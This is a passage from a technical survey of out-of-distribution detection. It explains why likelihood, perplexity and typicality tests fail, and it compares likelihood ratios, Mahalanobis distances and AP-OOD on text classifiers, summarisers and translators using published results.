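Here H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how unpredictable its samples are even to someone who knows q. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise that comes from using p to predict them, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For p's own samples the average is simply −H(p). Inputs from q therefore have a higher average likelihood than inputs from p whenever

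H(q) + KL(q‖p) < H(p)

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this identity to explain the image results. Images of house numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles and presumably have much lower entropy, which can outweigh a large divergence. This difference in entropy also explains why the effect occurs in only one direction. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms, because entropy is hard to estimate for data with thousands of dimensions.

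We can calculate the effect exactly for a sequence of biased coin flips, which is closer to text than an image is. Suppose the reference distribution is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. A particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for 13% of the probability. About 94% of samples have between 85 and 95 heads, so a sequence of all heads is very unusual even though it is the most probable one.

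Now let other coins produce the sequences while the 90% coin remains the model. The figures are in nats per flip, the unit of information for natural logarithms:

| Coin that produces the flips | H(q) | KL(q‖p) | Average −log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% heads (the reference) | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Always heads | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 95% heads | 0.199 | 0.017 | 0.215 |
| 50% heads | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.204 |

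A detector that flags low likelihood easily catches the fair coin but misses the two-headed coin, whose sequences get the highest possible likelihood. The detector's AUROC on the 95% coin is about 0.09, far worse than guessing, even though the model of the reference coin is exact. Dividing by length doesn't help, because all the sequences are equally long.

A higher average does not necessarily mean that nearly every OOD input scores higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that an input from q has a higher likelihood than an input from p with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the gap between the two average log-likelihoods and σ² is the sum of their variances. For the two-headed coin, the bound is 91% and the actual probability is above 99.99%.

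Repetitive text is like the all-heads sequence. A page that repeats one phrase becomes predictable after the first few repetitions, so a language model gives it a low perplexity even if no document in the reference data looks like it. The sentence pairs padded with "and true is true" are a mild example, and they had lower perplexity than normal pairs.

### Comparing the likelihood with a background

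If simple inputs get high likelihoods because they are simple, one repair is to measure simplicity and subtract it. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, did this with ordinary file compression. They first made images of random noise progressively coarser, until each was a single colour, and the likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose at each step. Across a dozen datasets, the compressed size of an image and its log-likelihood had a correlation stronger than −0.9. Their score is

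S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where both terms are in bits per dimension and L(x) is the compressed size of the image. An input counts as OOD if the model needs many more bits for it than the compressor does.

For house numbers against CIFAR-10, correcting Glow's likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950. The gain was smaller for CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other objects and is about as complex as CIFAR-10. There, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. The 0.736 probably overstates how well the score detects OOD images. Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the model's training images, and CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.618 on that comparison, so the score partly detects that the model has not seen an image before.

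A compressor implicitly defines a probability model that assigns probability 2⁻ᴸ to an input that compresses to L bits. The corrected score is therefore the log of the likelihood ratio between this general model and the specific one. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) introduced a similar correction after finding that likelihood also fails on DNA sequences, which, like text, are strings of discrete symbols. The paper attributes the failure to statistics common to all the data, such as how often each letter occurs, which dominate the likelihood. Its method trains a second, background model r on randomly altered copies of the training data, computes log p(x) − log r(x), and treats a low value as a sign that the input is OOD.

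The entropy argument shows why a ratio helps. Averaged over inputs from q, the entropy cancels:

E_q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p)

The likelihood ratio measures whether an input is closer to the reference model or to the background model r, so the choice of r determines what the detector can find. If the background is a fair coin, every sequence has the same probability under r, and the ratio ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood does. If the background is a 99% coin, the log-ratio is +14.4 for a sequence with 90 heads and −9.5 for all heads, so the detector catches the two-headed coin. But a sequence with 50 heads gets +110, which makes a fair coin look more in-distribution than the reference itself.

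*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* argues that the ratio is a principled method rather than an ad hoc fix. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the ratio of q to p would be the best possible test if q were known. A background model is a guess at q, and using likelihood alone amounts to guessing that all inputs are equally probable under q.

Bad guesses are costly. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared the methods on a variational autoencoder trained on Fashion-MNIST, with these AUROCs:

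| OOD images | Likelihood | Ratio to a background model | Complexity-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Both repairs fix the well-known failure, and each lowers detection to about chance on some easy case. The paper reporting this was promoting a rival method, but *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern elsewhere. With house numbers as the reference data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, plain likelihood separates the two almost perfectly, and several published repairs do worse. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that a new detector should at least match likelihood everywhere, and they regard the cause of the original failure as unresolved.

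### Testing for typicality

All heads is odd because its likelihood is too high, so a detector could flag likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. They had noticed that the CIFAR-10 model never generates anything like a house number, although it gives house numbers such high likelihoods. For a batch of M inputs, the test flags the batch as OOD if

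| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

where H is the model's entropy, which they estimated from the average on the training data. They set ε by resampling held-out reference data, aiming for about 1% false alarms.

With Glow as the model and CIFAR-10 as the reference, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. It did much worse where the likelihoods overlapped, flagging only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even with 150 images in each. When the reference was CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same likelihoods as the faces, and no threshold could separate them. Results also varied by model. With Fashion-MNIST as the reference and pictures of letters as the OOD inputs, the test flagged all batches of 25 under Glow but only 1% under PixelCNN. An operator who has to decide about each prompt separately cannot use larger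 batches to improve detection.

Short sequences are a problem too. Ten flips of the 90% coin come up all heads 35% of the time, so that result is no longer unusual. Longer sequences can be a problem as well. A sequence of 90 heads followed by 10 tails passes the test because its likelihood is exactly typical, although anyone who saw it would suspect that something had changed after the ninetieth flip.

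That gap is unavoidable for a test that reduces each input to one number. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that for practically any such score there are OOD distributions on which it does no better than guessing, even with perfect knowledge of p. They construct one by keeping the distribution of scores the same and changing which inputs produce each score. For example, whenever the reference coin would have produced 90 heads and 10 tails in any order, the OOD source produces 90 heads followed by 10 tails. A developer therefore has to say which OOD inputs matter before anyone can call one detector better than another. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) based a different test on the same mismatch between the typical set and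 the region of high density.

### Is the model to blame after all?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject typicality as the explanation of the image results. That explanation requires house numbers to be possible, though very rare, samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution. They think it more plausible that even infinitely many samples would not include one. A perfect model would then give house numbers zero probability, and low likelihood would detect them without error. Since real models give them high likelihoods, the models must be wrong. The error can be small by the usual standards, because a model can generate good images and score well on held-out data while still assigning too high a likelihood to images from outside the distribution.

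In the entropy equation, this means that KL(q‖p) should be infinite but training has left it finite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that a poor fit may therefore be part of the problem. One source of misfit could be the Gaussian noise that models such as Glow start from. This noise has a single peak, while a dataset of shoes and trousers has several clusters. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) gave the noise one peak per cluster, and the likelihood of digits under a clothing model fell sharply. But digits still had high likelihoods when a model with single-peaked noise was trained on only one kind of clothing, so the number of peaks cannot be the whole cause.

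The dispute matters less for text. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so no string is impossible for a language model, and its divergence from any set of finite texts is finite. Real corpora also contain repetitive and formulaic texts, such as tables, boilerplate and song lyrics. As in the coin example, reference and OOD inputs overlap, so a perfect model would not remove the problem, and estimation error adds to it.

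### Does a change of representation matter for text?

Another objection concerns the meaning of density itself. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, pointed out that the density of a continuous quantity depends on how one chooses to describe it. If an invertible function f gives a new description f(x) of the same object, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

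where the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Take squares whose sides are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Described by its side, every square has density 1, so none is more normal than another. Described by its area, a square with side 0.1 has density 5 and a square with side 1 has density 0.5. The squares are the same and the description loses no information, yet a density threshold would now flag the large ones.

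Le Lan and Dinh proved that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of description can give each point of a well-behaved distribution any chosen positive density. Another such change makes all densities equal, after which neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can find any outliers. They conclude that neither pixel values nor a network's features are inherently the right description, and that anyone who thresholds a density is making an unstated assumption about which description is right. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because a change of description multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels.

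The proof does not carry over to text, because a language model assigns probabilities to separate strings, with no continuous space between them to stretch. Replacing each string with a unique number would leave the probabilities unchanged. The entropy argument does hold for discrete data without modification, and the coin is an example of it.

But text has a looser version of the same problem, as Le Lan and Dinh note, because someone has to decide what counts as one outcome. "The minister resigned" and "The minister has stepped down" are different strings with separate probabilities. If the outcome of interest is the news they report, its probability is the sum over every way of phrasing it, so an event with many natural phrasings can be likely even though each phrasing is improbable. The choice of language and steps such as reducing words to their dictionary forms also change which texts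 count as the same.

The likelihood computed for a text also depends on the tokeniser. A tokeniser might store "unhappy" as one token or as "un" and "happy", and the full probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to split it. In practice, people compute the probability of only the split that the tokeniser produces. The split also affects perplexity, which averages the log-probability over the tokens. Suppose two models both give a sentence a total log-probability of −20 nats, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 20. The perplexities are 7.4 and 2.7. A perplexity threshold therefore applies only to the tokeniser it was set for. Even under one model, perplexities for English texts are not comparable with those for texts in a language that the tokeniser splits into shorter pieces.

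Some correction for length is still necessary. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used the likelihood of whole texts, with posts from online newsgroups as the reference and single sentences from film reviews as OOD. The AUROC was 0.008, because the posts are much longer than the sentences and so have lower likelihoods. Averaging per token removes this direct effect, but long texts still tend to have lower perplexity than short ones from the same source, because the model predicts their later words with more context.

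### The fine-tuned model against its base

A developer of a specialised language model usually has a suitable background model already. The base model, before fine-tuning, has learned from a broad sample of human writing, and the fine-tuned model has learned the reference data in addition. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues score a text x by

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

and read a high value as OOD. Both models process the same tokens, so whatever makes a text easy or hard for any language model, including its length and repetitiveness, largely cancels. In the case of the BBC summariser, fine-tuning should raise the probability of news reports much more than that of recipes, so a recipe gets a higher ratio than a news report. A report of a false resignation would still pass.

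The experiments used Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. These are the AUROCs for Llama 2 7B:

| Reference texts | OOD texts | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Five kinds of request to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | Two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
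| 150 kinds of request (CLINC150) | Requests of no listed kind | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Legitimate Enron emails | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

On the newsgroup data, the ratio works where likelihood fails, but the results do not show that it is better than other detectors, because a feature distance from an earlier study also scored 1.000 against the film-review sentences. On CLINC150, a Mahalanobis detector that used the 150 class labels reached 0.982. An earlier comparison using GPT-2, a much smaller model, found the ratio worse than a rival method. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement to scale.

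The text messages show how the ratio can fail when the background model is poorly chosen. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and the base model assigns higher probability to ordinary language. Misspelt spam is therefore improbable under both models, and the ratio does little to identify it. A larger model did not help, as the ratio's AUROC fell to 0.810 with 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the background model on examples of spam raised the AUROC of the 7B version to 1.000, but this requires knowing in advance what the OOD texts look like.

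The ratio requires two models, but not necessarily two full copies. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and learns small additional matrices, so they can switch between the two models by adding or removing those matrices. Yang and colleagues describe a related detector that works with the LoRA weights while they are still separate. Other detectors use neither likelihood nor fine-tuning. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tests detectors without labels on the features of unmodified pretrained models, for both language and images. Performance improved with feature quality, and the gap between a detector that uses an input's neighbourhood and one that uses the overall shape of the data disappeared as the models grew. If that holds widely,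 the choice of features matters more than the formula applied to them.

### The likelihood of the input and of the output

So far x has been a text that someone else wrote. A language model can also compute p(y | x), the probability of its own response y to a prompt x, and this measures something different. The model chose y, usually by sampling from that same distribution. Averaged over such samples,

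E[−log p(y | x)] = H(p(· | x))

which is the entropy of the model's possible responses. A low output likelihood therefore mainly shows that the model had many options, which bears on whether it is uncertain and only indirectly on whether the prompt is unusual. "Write a poem about a cat" is an ordinary prompt with countless possible responses, each of them improbable. The copyright notice in response to a CNN article is the reverse, because a model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence produces it with high probability. The perplexity of generated summaries and translations has this ambiguity as well.

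Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had to deal with both quantities when they tried to detect questions outside a specialised model's subject. Questions are often too short to reveal much, so they also had the model generate an answer and computed ratios for the answer. They tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, and law-chat, a version adapted to law. Asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, MetaMath calculated that 30 of 50 states is 60%, multiplied 60% by 50 and answered "30". The AUROCs were:

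| Model | OOD questions | Ratio for the question | Ratio for the answer alone | Ratio for the answer given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | About a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| MetaMath | Yes or no (BoolQ) | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| MetaMath | Physical common sense (PIQA) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| law-chat | About a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| law-chat | Yes or no (BoolQ) | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
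| law-chat | Physical common sense (PIQA) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Only the ratio for the answer alone, which treats the answer as a free-standing text, beats chance in every row. The ratio for the answer given the question is the best of the three for mathematics but ranks inputs in the wrong order for law. A likely reason is that this ratio measures how much fine-tuning changed the response, rather than familiarity. Averaged over the fine-tuned model's answers to a question, its logarithm is minus the divergence between the fine-tuned and the base model's answers to that question. If fine-tuning changes answers mostly within its own subject, the two models still agree on unfamiliar questions, so those questions stand out. If it changes answers more on other subjects, the ranking is reversed.

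## Detectors on text classifiers, summarisers and translators

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances use a language model's features rather than its output probabilities. Among language models, text classifiers are the easiest to try them on, because the classes still define the clusters.

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort requests to a digital assistant into known intents, then measured how well different detectors flagged requests with other intents. On CLINC150, which has 150 known intents, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest intent had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for softmax confidence and 0.914 for a likelihood ratio between two small language models.

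The Mahalanobis distance worked well because of how fine-tuning had arranged the features. The mean feature vectors of the 150 intents had almost the same length and were at right angles to one another, and each request lay close to the mean of its intent. Requests with known intents therefore occupied only about 150 directions of a much larger space. Because they hardly varied in the other directions, the distance gives a large weight to even small deviations there, and requests with unknown intents had such deviations. RoBERTa's features did not have this pattern before fine-tuning.

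Most of the remaining errors involved requests close in meaning to a known intent. For example, an assistant that could send text messages also accepted a request to read one. Some errors came from the benchmark, which labelled a request for the day's weather forecast as OOD although weather was a known intent.

### Nearly perfect detection without fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found that fine-tuning can also do harm. They computed distances in the features of RoBERTa as it came from pretraining, and compared them with distances after fine-tuning on the reference data. With newsgroup posts as the reference, the pretrained features separated six of seven other datasets perfectly, to three decimal places. These are some of the AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance, where "fine-tuned" means ordinary classifier training:

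| Reference texts | OOD texts | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.990 | 0.961 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| News stories in some categories | News stories in other categories | 0.550 | 0.877 |

Before fine-tuning, the mean vectors of the twenty newsgroup topics were on average 1.5 degrees apart. The posts formed one tight cluster, and the other datasets formed separate clusters. After one pass of fine-tuning, the topics were about 91 degrees apart, and unfamiliar texts fell between them. In the last row, all the stories come from one collection and share a cluster, so detection with the pretrained features is little better than chance until fine-tuning separates the categories.

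Chen and colleagues had found a similar reversal between background and semantic shifts, but here it mattered more whether the OOD texts came from another source than whether their labels were new. Newsgroup posts and RTE sentence pairs differ in topic and task as well as style. Uppaal and colleagues count this difference as a semantic shift, yet the pretrained features still did better.

The pretrained features were best for detection but poor for classification. When Uppaal and colleagues trained only a new last layer on top of them, accuracy reached 61% after 100 passes through the data, against 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. Stopping fine-tuning early is a compromise between detection and classification. With one fine-tuning method, the AUROC on the RTE pairs fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten.

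If the class means nearly coincide, the labels can't contribute much to the distance. Podolskiy and colleagues had already tried using one mean for all classes, which worked about as well as the original and was less sensitive to the amount of training data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) likewise describes a detector built from Mahalanobis distances using unlabelled texts. Text generators have no class labels, so they need a version that works without them.

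### One Gaussian and a background

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, ran the first systematic test of such distances on generators. Their summariser was PEGASUS, a pretrained model that they fine-tuned on XSUM, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Their translator was a smaller model trained on WMT15, a collection of English sentences with French translations. Both models have an encoder, which computes a feature vector hᵢ for each of the L input tokens, and a decoder, which computes a vector gᵢ for each of the T output tokens. Ren and colleagues averaged each set:

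z = (1/L) Σᵢ hᵢ and v = (1/T) Σᵢ gᵢ

They then fitted one Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance S, to the vectors z of 10,000 BBC articles. The input score, M(z), is the Mahalanobis distance from z to this single mean, instead of using one mean per class.

For the output score, they fitted a second Gaussian to the vectors v of the human-written summaries and measured how far each generated summary was from it.

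Their preferred score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian:

RM(z) = M(z) − M₀(z)

For summarisation, the background was 10,000 documents from C4, a broad collection of web pages. For translation, it was ParaCrawl, a large crawl of translated web sentences. The output background was the text the model generated from these inputs. This requires no human summaries of web pages, and the model's faulty outputs on unfamiliar pages should contrast more strongly with good summaries than human-written ones would.

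The relative distance is a likelihood ratio computed on features. A Gaussian's log-density is −M(z)/2 plus a constant, so

RM(z) = 2 log(p₀(z) / p(z)) + constant

where p and p₀ are the densities of the reference and background Gaussians. Take two features with invented values, both with a mean of 0. The first has a standard deviation of 1 among BBC articles and 3 among web pages, while the second has a standard deviation of 1 in both. A text with a value of 4 on the first feature adds 16 to M and 1.8 to M₀, so its relative distance rises by 14.2. A value of 4 on the second feature adds 16 to both, and nothing to the difference. The plain distance treats the two deviations alike, whereas the relative distance ignores a deviation that is just as rare on the web.

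In image classification, the relative distance does not require outside data. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues, 2024) explains that the background is a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, ignoring the classes. With ImageNet as the reference, this raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.55 to 0.77. A generator has no classes, so the same method would make the reference and background Gaussians identical and every relative distance zero. The background data for a generator therefore has to come from somewhere else.

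Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to tell reference features from background features and used its logit for the background as an OOD score. If the two Gaussians have the same covariance, the relative distance has the same linear form as this classifier.

### The results on summaries

The OOD texts were news from CNN and the Daily Mail, news from 38 publishers (Newsroom), personal stories from Reddit, and casual dialogues (SAMSum). Ren and colleagues extended the detectors that need logits by averaging their values over the output tokens. The AUROCs were:

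| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: Mahalanobis distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input: relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output: softmax confidence | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.877 | 0.826 |
| Output: energy | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Output: perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Output: nearest-neighbour distance | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
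| Output: Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output: relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Output: logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Perplexity did worse than chance at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles as out-of-distribution, because the model's summaries of them tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. Softmax confidence and energy also failed on these articles. A summary with low perplexity can still be useless. For example, the model gave the same copyright notice as its summary of an article about a man fleeing the police and of another about a crisp shaped like a skull, and human raters gave both summaries the lowest possible mark.

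The feature distances did much better, and the relative distance reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a third set of conversations, from online forums. For summaries, the output was usually more informative than the input. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because a failed summary, such as repeated or irrelevant text, looks very different from the human summaries used as the reference.

### The law texts that no method flagged

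On translation, the input's relative distance had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.87 on three other news test sets, 0.84 on medical texts, and 0.94 to 0.97 on computing texts, film subtitles, Koran passages and Reddit comments. Perplexity had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.66. No method worked on legal texts, where AUROCs were between 0.36 and 0.51.

Ren and colleagues looked to vocabulary for an explanation. Of the distinct words in the legal texts, 48.8% also occurred in a sample of the training data, a higher share than for any other test set and even for held-out WMT15 data (45.4%). The translator also handled the legal texts best. Its translations of them scored 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for the held-out data. All the detectors therefore failed on the legal texts under the source definition of OOD, but were right not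 to flag them under the performance definition.

But the detectors' scores don't simply reflect output quality either. The translator also did better on one news test set (0.731) than on the held-out data, yet the relative distance separated that set from the reference with an AUROC of 0.80.

### Withholding the worst outputs

Refusing every OOD input loses many good outputs. Ren and colleagues therefore tested selective generation, in which the system estimates the quality of each output and withholds those with low estimates. They paid crowd workers to rate 400 summaries, 100 from each of four datasets, on a scale of 1 to 5, and took the median of three ratings for each summary.

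The table compares the average rating with how well three scores ranked the summaries by quality, measured by Kendall's τ. τ is 1 if a score orders every pair of summaries correctly, 0 if it is unrelated to quality, and −1 if it orders every pair backwards. A positive τ means that a lower perplexity or distance tends to go with a higher rating.

| Articles | Average rating | τ, perplexity | τ, relative distance of input | τ, relative distance of output |
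|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM (the reference) | 3.49 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 3.12 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| Reddit | 2.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| SAMSum | 1.88 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| All four together | – | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Readers rated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles only slightly lower than summaries of BBC articles, although the output distance distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.958. Rejecting all the CNN and Daily Mail articles would withhold many summaries that readers found acceptable.

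The input distance seems to predict summary quality well when all four datasets are pooled, but it is almost unrelated to quality within three of them. Most of its apparent success comes from separating the datasets, which differ in average quality. The output distance gives some information about the quality of individual summaries, at least on unfamiliar kinds of text. Perplexity, by contrast, is most useful on familiar articles.

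Ren and colleagues therefore combined the two by converting each score to a percentile rank among the test examples and adding the ranks. This raised τ over all four datasets to 0.42, compared with 0.38 for a separate model that checks whether an article supports its summary. On CNN and Daily Mail articles alone, the combination raised τ from 0.19 for perplexity to 0.35, but on BBC articles it made no difference. When the system withheld the summaries with the worst combined scores first, it mostly discarded those of Reddit stories and dialogues, and kept almost all the news summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total.

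The logistic regression was the best at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles but worse at predicting quality, with a pooled τ of only 0.21 on outputs. Its scores for news from other publishers largely overlapped with its scores for dialogues, whereas the relative distance placed that news between the BBC articles and the dialogues. A detector that separates datasets better can therefore be less useful for deciding what to withhold.

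For translation, perplexity correlated more strongly with BLEURT than the input distance did within every dataset, with τ between 0.22 and 0.39 compared with −0.07 to 0.20. On the pooled data, however, the combination reached 0.36, compared with 0.29 for perplexity alone.

### Tokens that cancel out in the average

Both of these distances start by averaging the token vectors, which can remove the information needed to detect an OOD sequence. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with sequences of two tokens that have two features each. A reference sequence has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). An OOD sequence has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Tokens like those in the OOD sequence never occur in the reference data, but both kinds of sequence average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

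Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It starts from the fact that a Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions wⱼ:

M(z) = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz − wⱼᵀμ)²

For each direction, AP-OOD gives more weight to the tokens that point that way. If zₛ is the vector of token s, its weight is

aₛⱼ = exp(β wⱼᵀzₛ) / Σᵣ exp(β wⱼᵀzᵣ)

and the distance becomes

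D = Σⱼ (Σₛ aₛⱼ wⱼᵀzₛ − mⱼ)²

where mⱼ is the same kind of weighted average over all the tokens in the training texts. The constant β controls how uneven the weights are. At β = 0 every token counts equally, and with as many directions as features (and texts of equal length), D reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

In the two-token example, take the single direction w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The tokens of a reference sequence have the values 2 and −2 along w. Their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average is 1.93, which is also the value of m. Both tokens of an OOD sequence have the value 0, and so does their average. The reference sequence therefore has a distance of 0, and the OOD sequence has a distance of 1.93², or 3.7. (In their own run of the example, Hofmann and colleagues based the weights on the distance between w and each token.)

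AP-OOD learns its directions wⱼ from the reference data by minimising the average distance of training texts. Shrinking every direction to zero would also make this distance small, so an extra term, −Σⱼ log‖wⱼ‖², prevents that.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the summarisation and translation tests with nearly the same datasets. They compared AP-OOD with several detectors, including Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to map the reference data into as small a ball as possible. The table gives the FPR95 (ID positive), averaged over the OOD datasets:

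| Detector | Summarisation, input | Summarisation, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 39.7% | 41.5% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 60.6% | 39.0% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Deep SVDD | 27.84% | 32.3% | 83.1% | 85.7% |
| Perplexity | – | 63.2% | – | 77.08% |
| AP-OOD | 4.67% | 16.3% | 75.3% | 70.37% |

The weighting appears to be responsible for the large gain on summarisation. When Hofmann and colleagues varied only β, the FPR95 on inputs fell from 58.6% at β = 0 to 4.0% at β = 0.25. But they found it hard to trace a high score to particular tokens in real outputs, so the method may not be finding isolated anomalies of the kind in the example.

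On translation, AP-OOD still missed about seven in ten OOD sentences. Single sentences give a detector less information than whole articles, and Ren and colleagues had noted that the translation datasets vary less for this reason. Perplexity was the best of the older methods on translation. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a sentence has fewer valid translations than an article has valid summaries, so uncertainty in a translation model's output is more likely to mean that the input is unfamiliar.

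Checking the input also saves time, because a system that rejects an article at this stage doesn't have to generate its summary. For a batch of 32 articles, AP-OOD took about 7 milliseconds and the encoder 28, while generating the summaries took 35 seconds.

### Two results for the same detector

The two papers disagree about the plain Mahalanobis distance of the output. These are their AUROCs for CNN and Daily Mail articles, with PEGASUS and XSUM in both cases:

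| Detector | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, input | 0.651 | 0.690 |
| Perplexity, output | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Mahalanobis distance, output | 0.944 | 0.627 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, output | 0.958 | 0.934 |

The first two rows nearly agree, so the models and test articles are probably much the same. The gap probably comes from the summaries used to fit the output Gaussian. Ren and colleagues used human-written summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues appear to have used summaries that the model generated from BBC articles. If the model sometimes produces faulty summaries of BBC articles too, those faults count as normal under the second Gaussian, and a similar fault on a CNN article no longer stands out. The relative distance would then correct most of the problem, because the same faults are common in the background outputs. The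 last row is consistent with this explanation.

Neither paper tested this explanation, and it can't account for every difference between their results. The nearest-neighbour distance on inputs, which doesn't use summaries, had an AUROC of 0.887 in one paper and 0.543 in the other. Hofmann and colleagues also used ten times as many reference texts, though that should have affected the input distance as well.

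The translation results differ even more. On computing texts, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.343 for perplexity, while Hofmann and colleagues measured 0.913. Each group trained its own translator, one for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000 with a different optimiser. Whatever the cause, a result for perplexity with one translator may not hold for another.

### How much depends on the background and the datasets

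Replacing ParaCrawl with single sentences from C4 as the background changed the AUROC of the relative input distance by 0.05 or less on every translation test set except the legal texts, where it fell from 0.39 to 0.27. Ren and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the choice of background. But both backgrounds are huge web crawls, so the test gives little evidence about narrow or badly matched ones, such as the background with which a likelihood ratio failed to detect misspelt spam.

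Background data also helps AP-OOD. When Hofmann and colleagues trained it on 10,000 web documents in addition to the reference texts, its FPR95 on summarisation inputs fell from 4.67% to 0.11%. Even the version they call unsupervised depends partly on such data, because they chose β and the number of directions by how well the detector recognised held-out web documents. They warn that the choice of background data determines where the boundary falls, and that the boundary may be in the wrong place if later OOD inputs differ from the background data.

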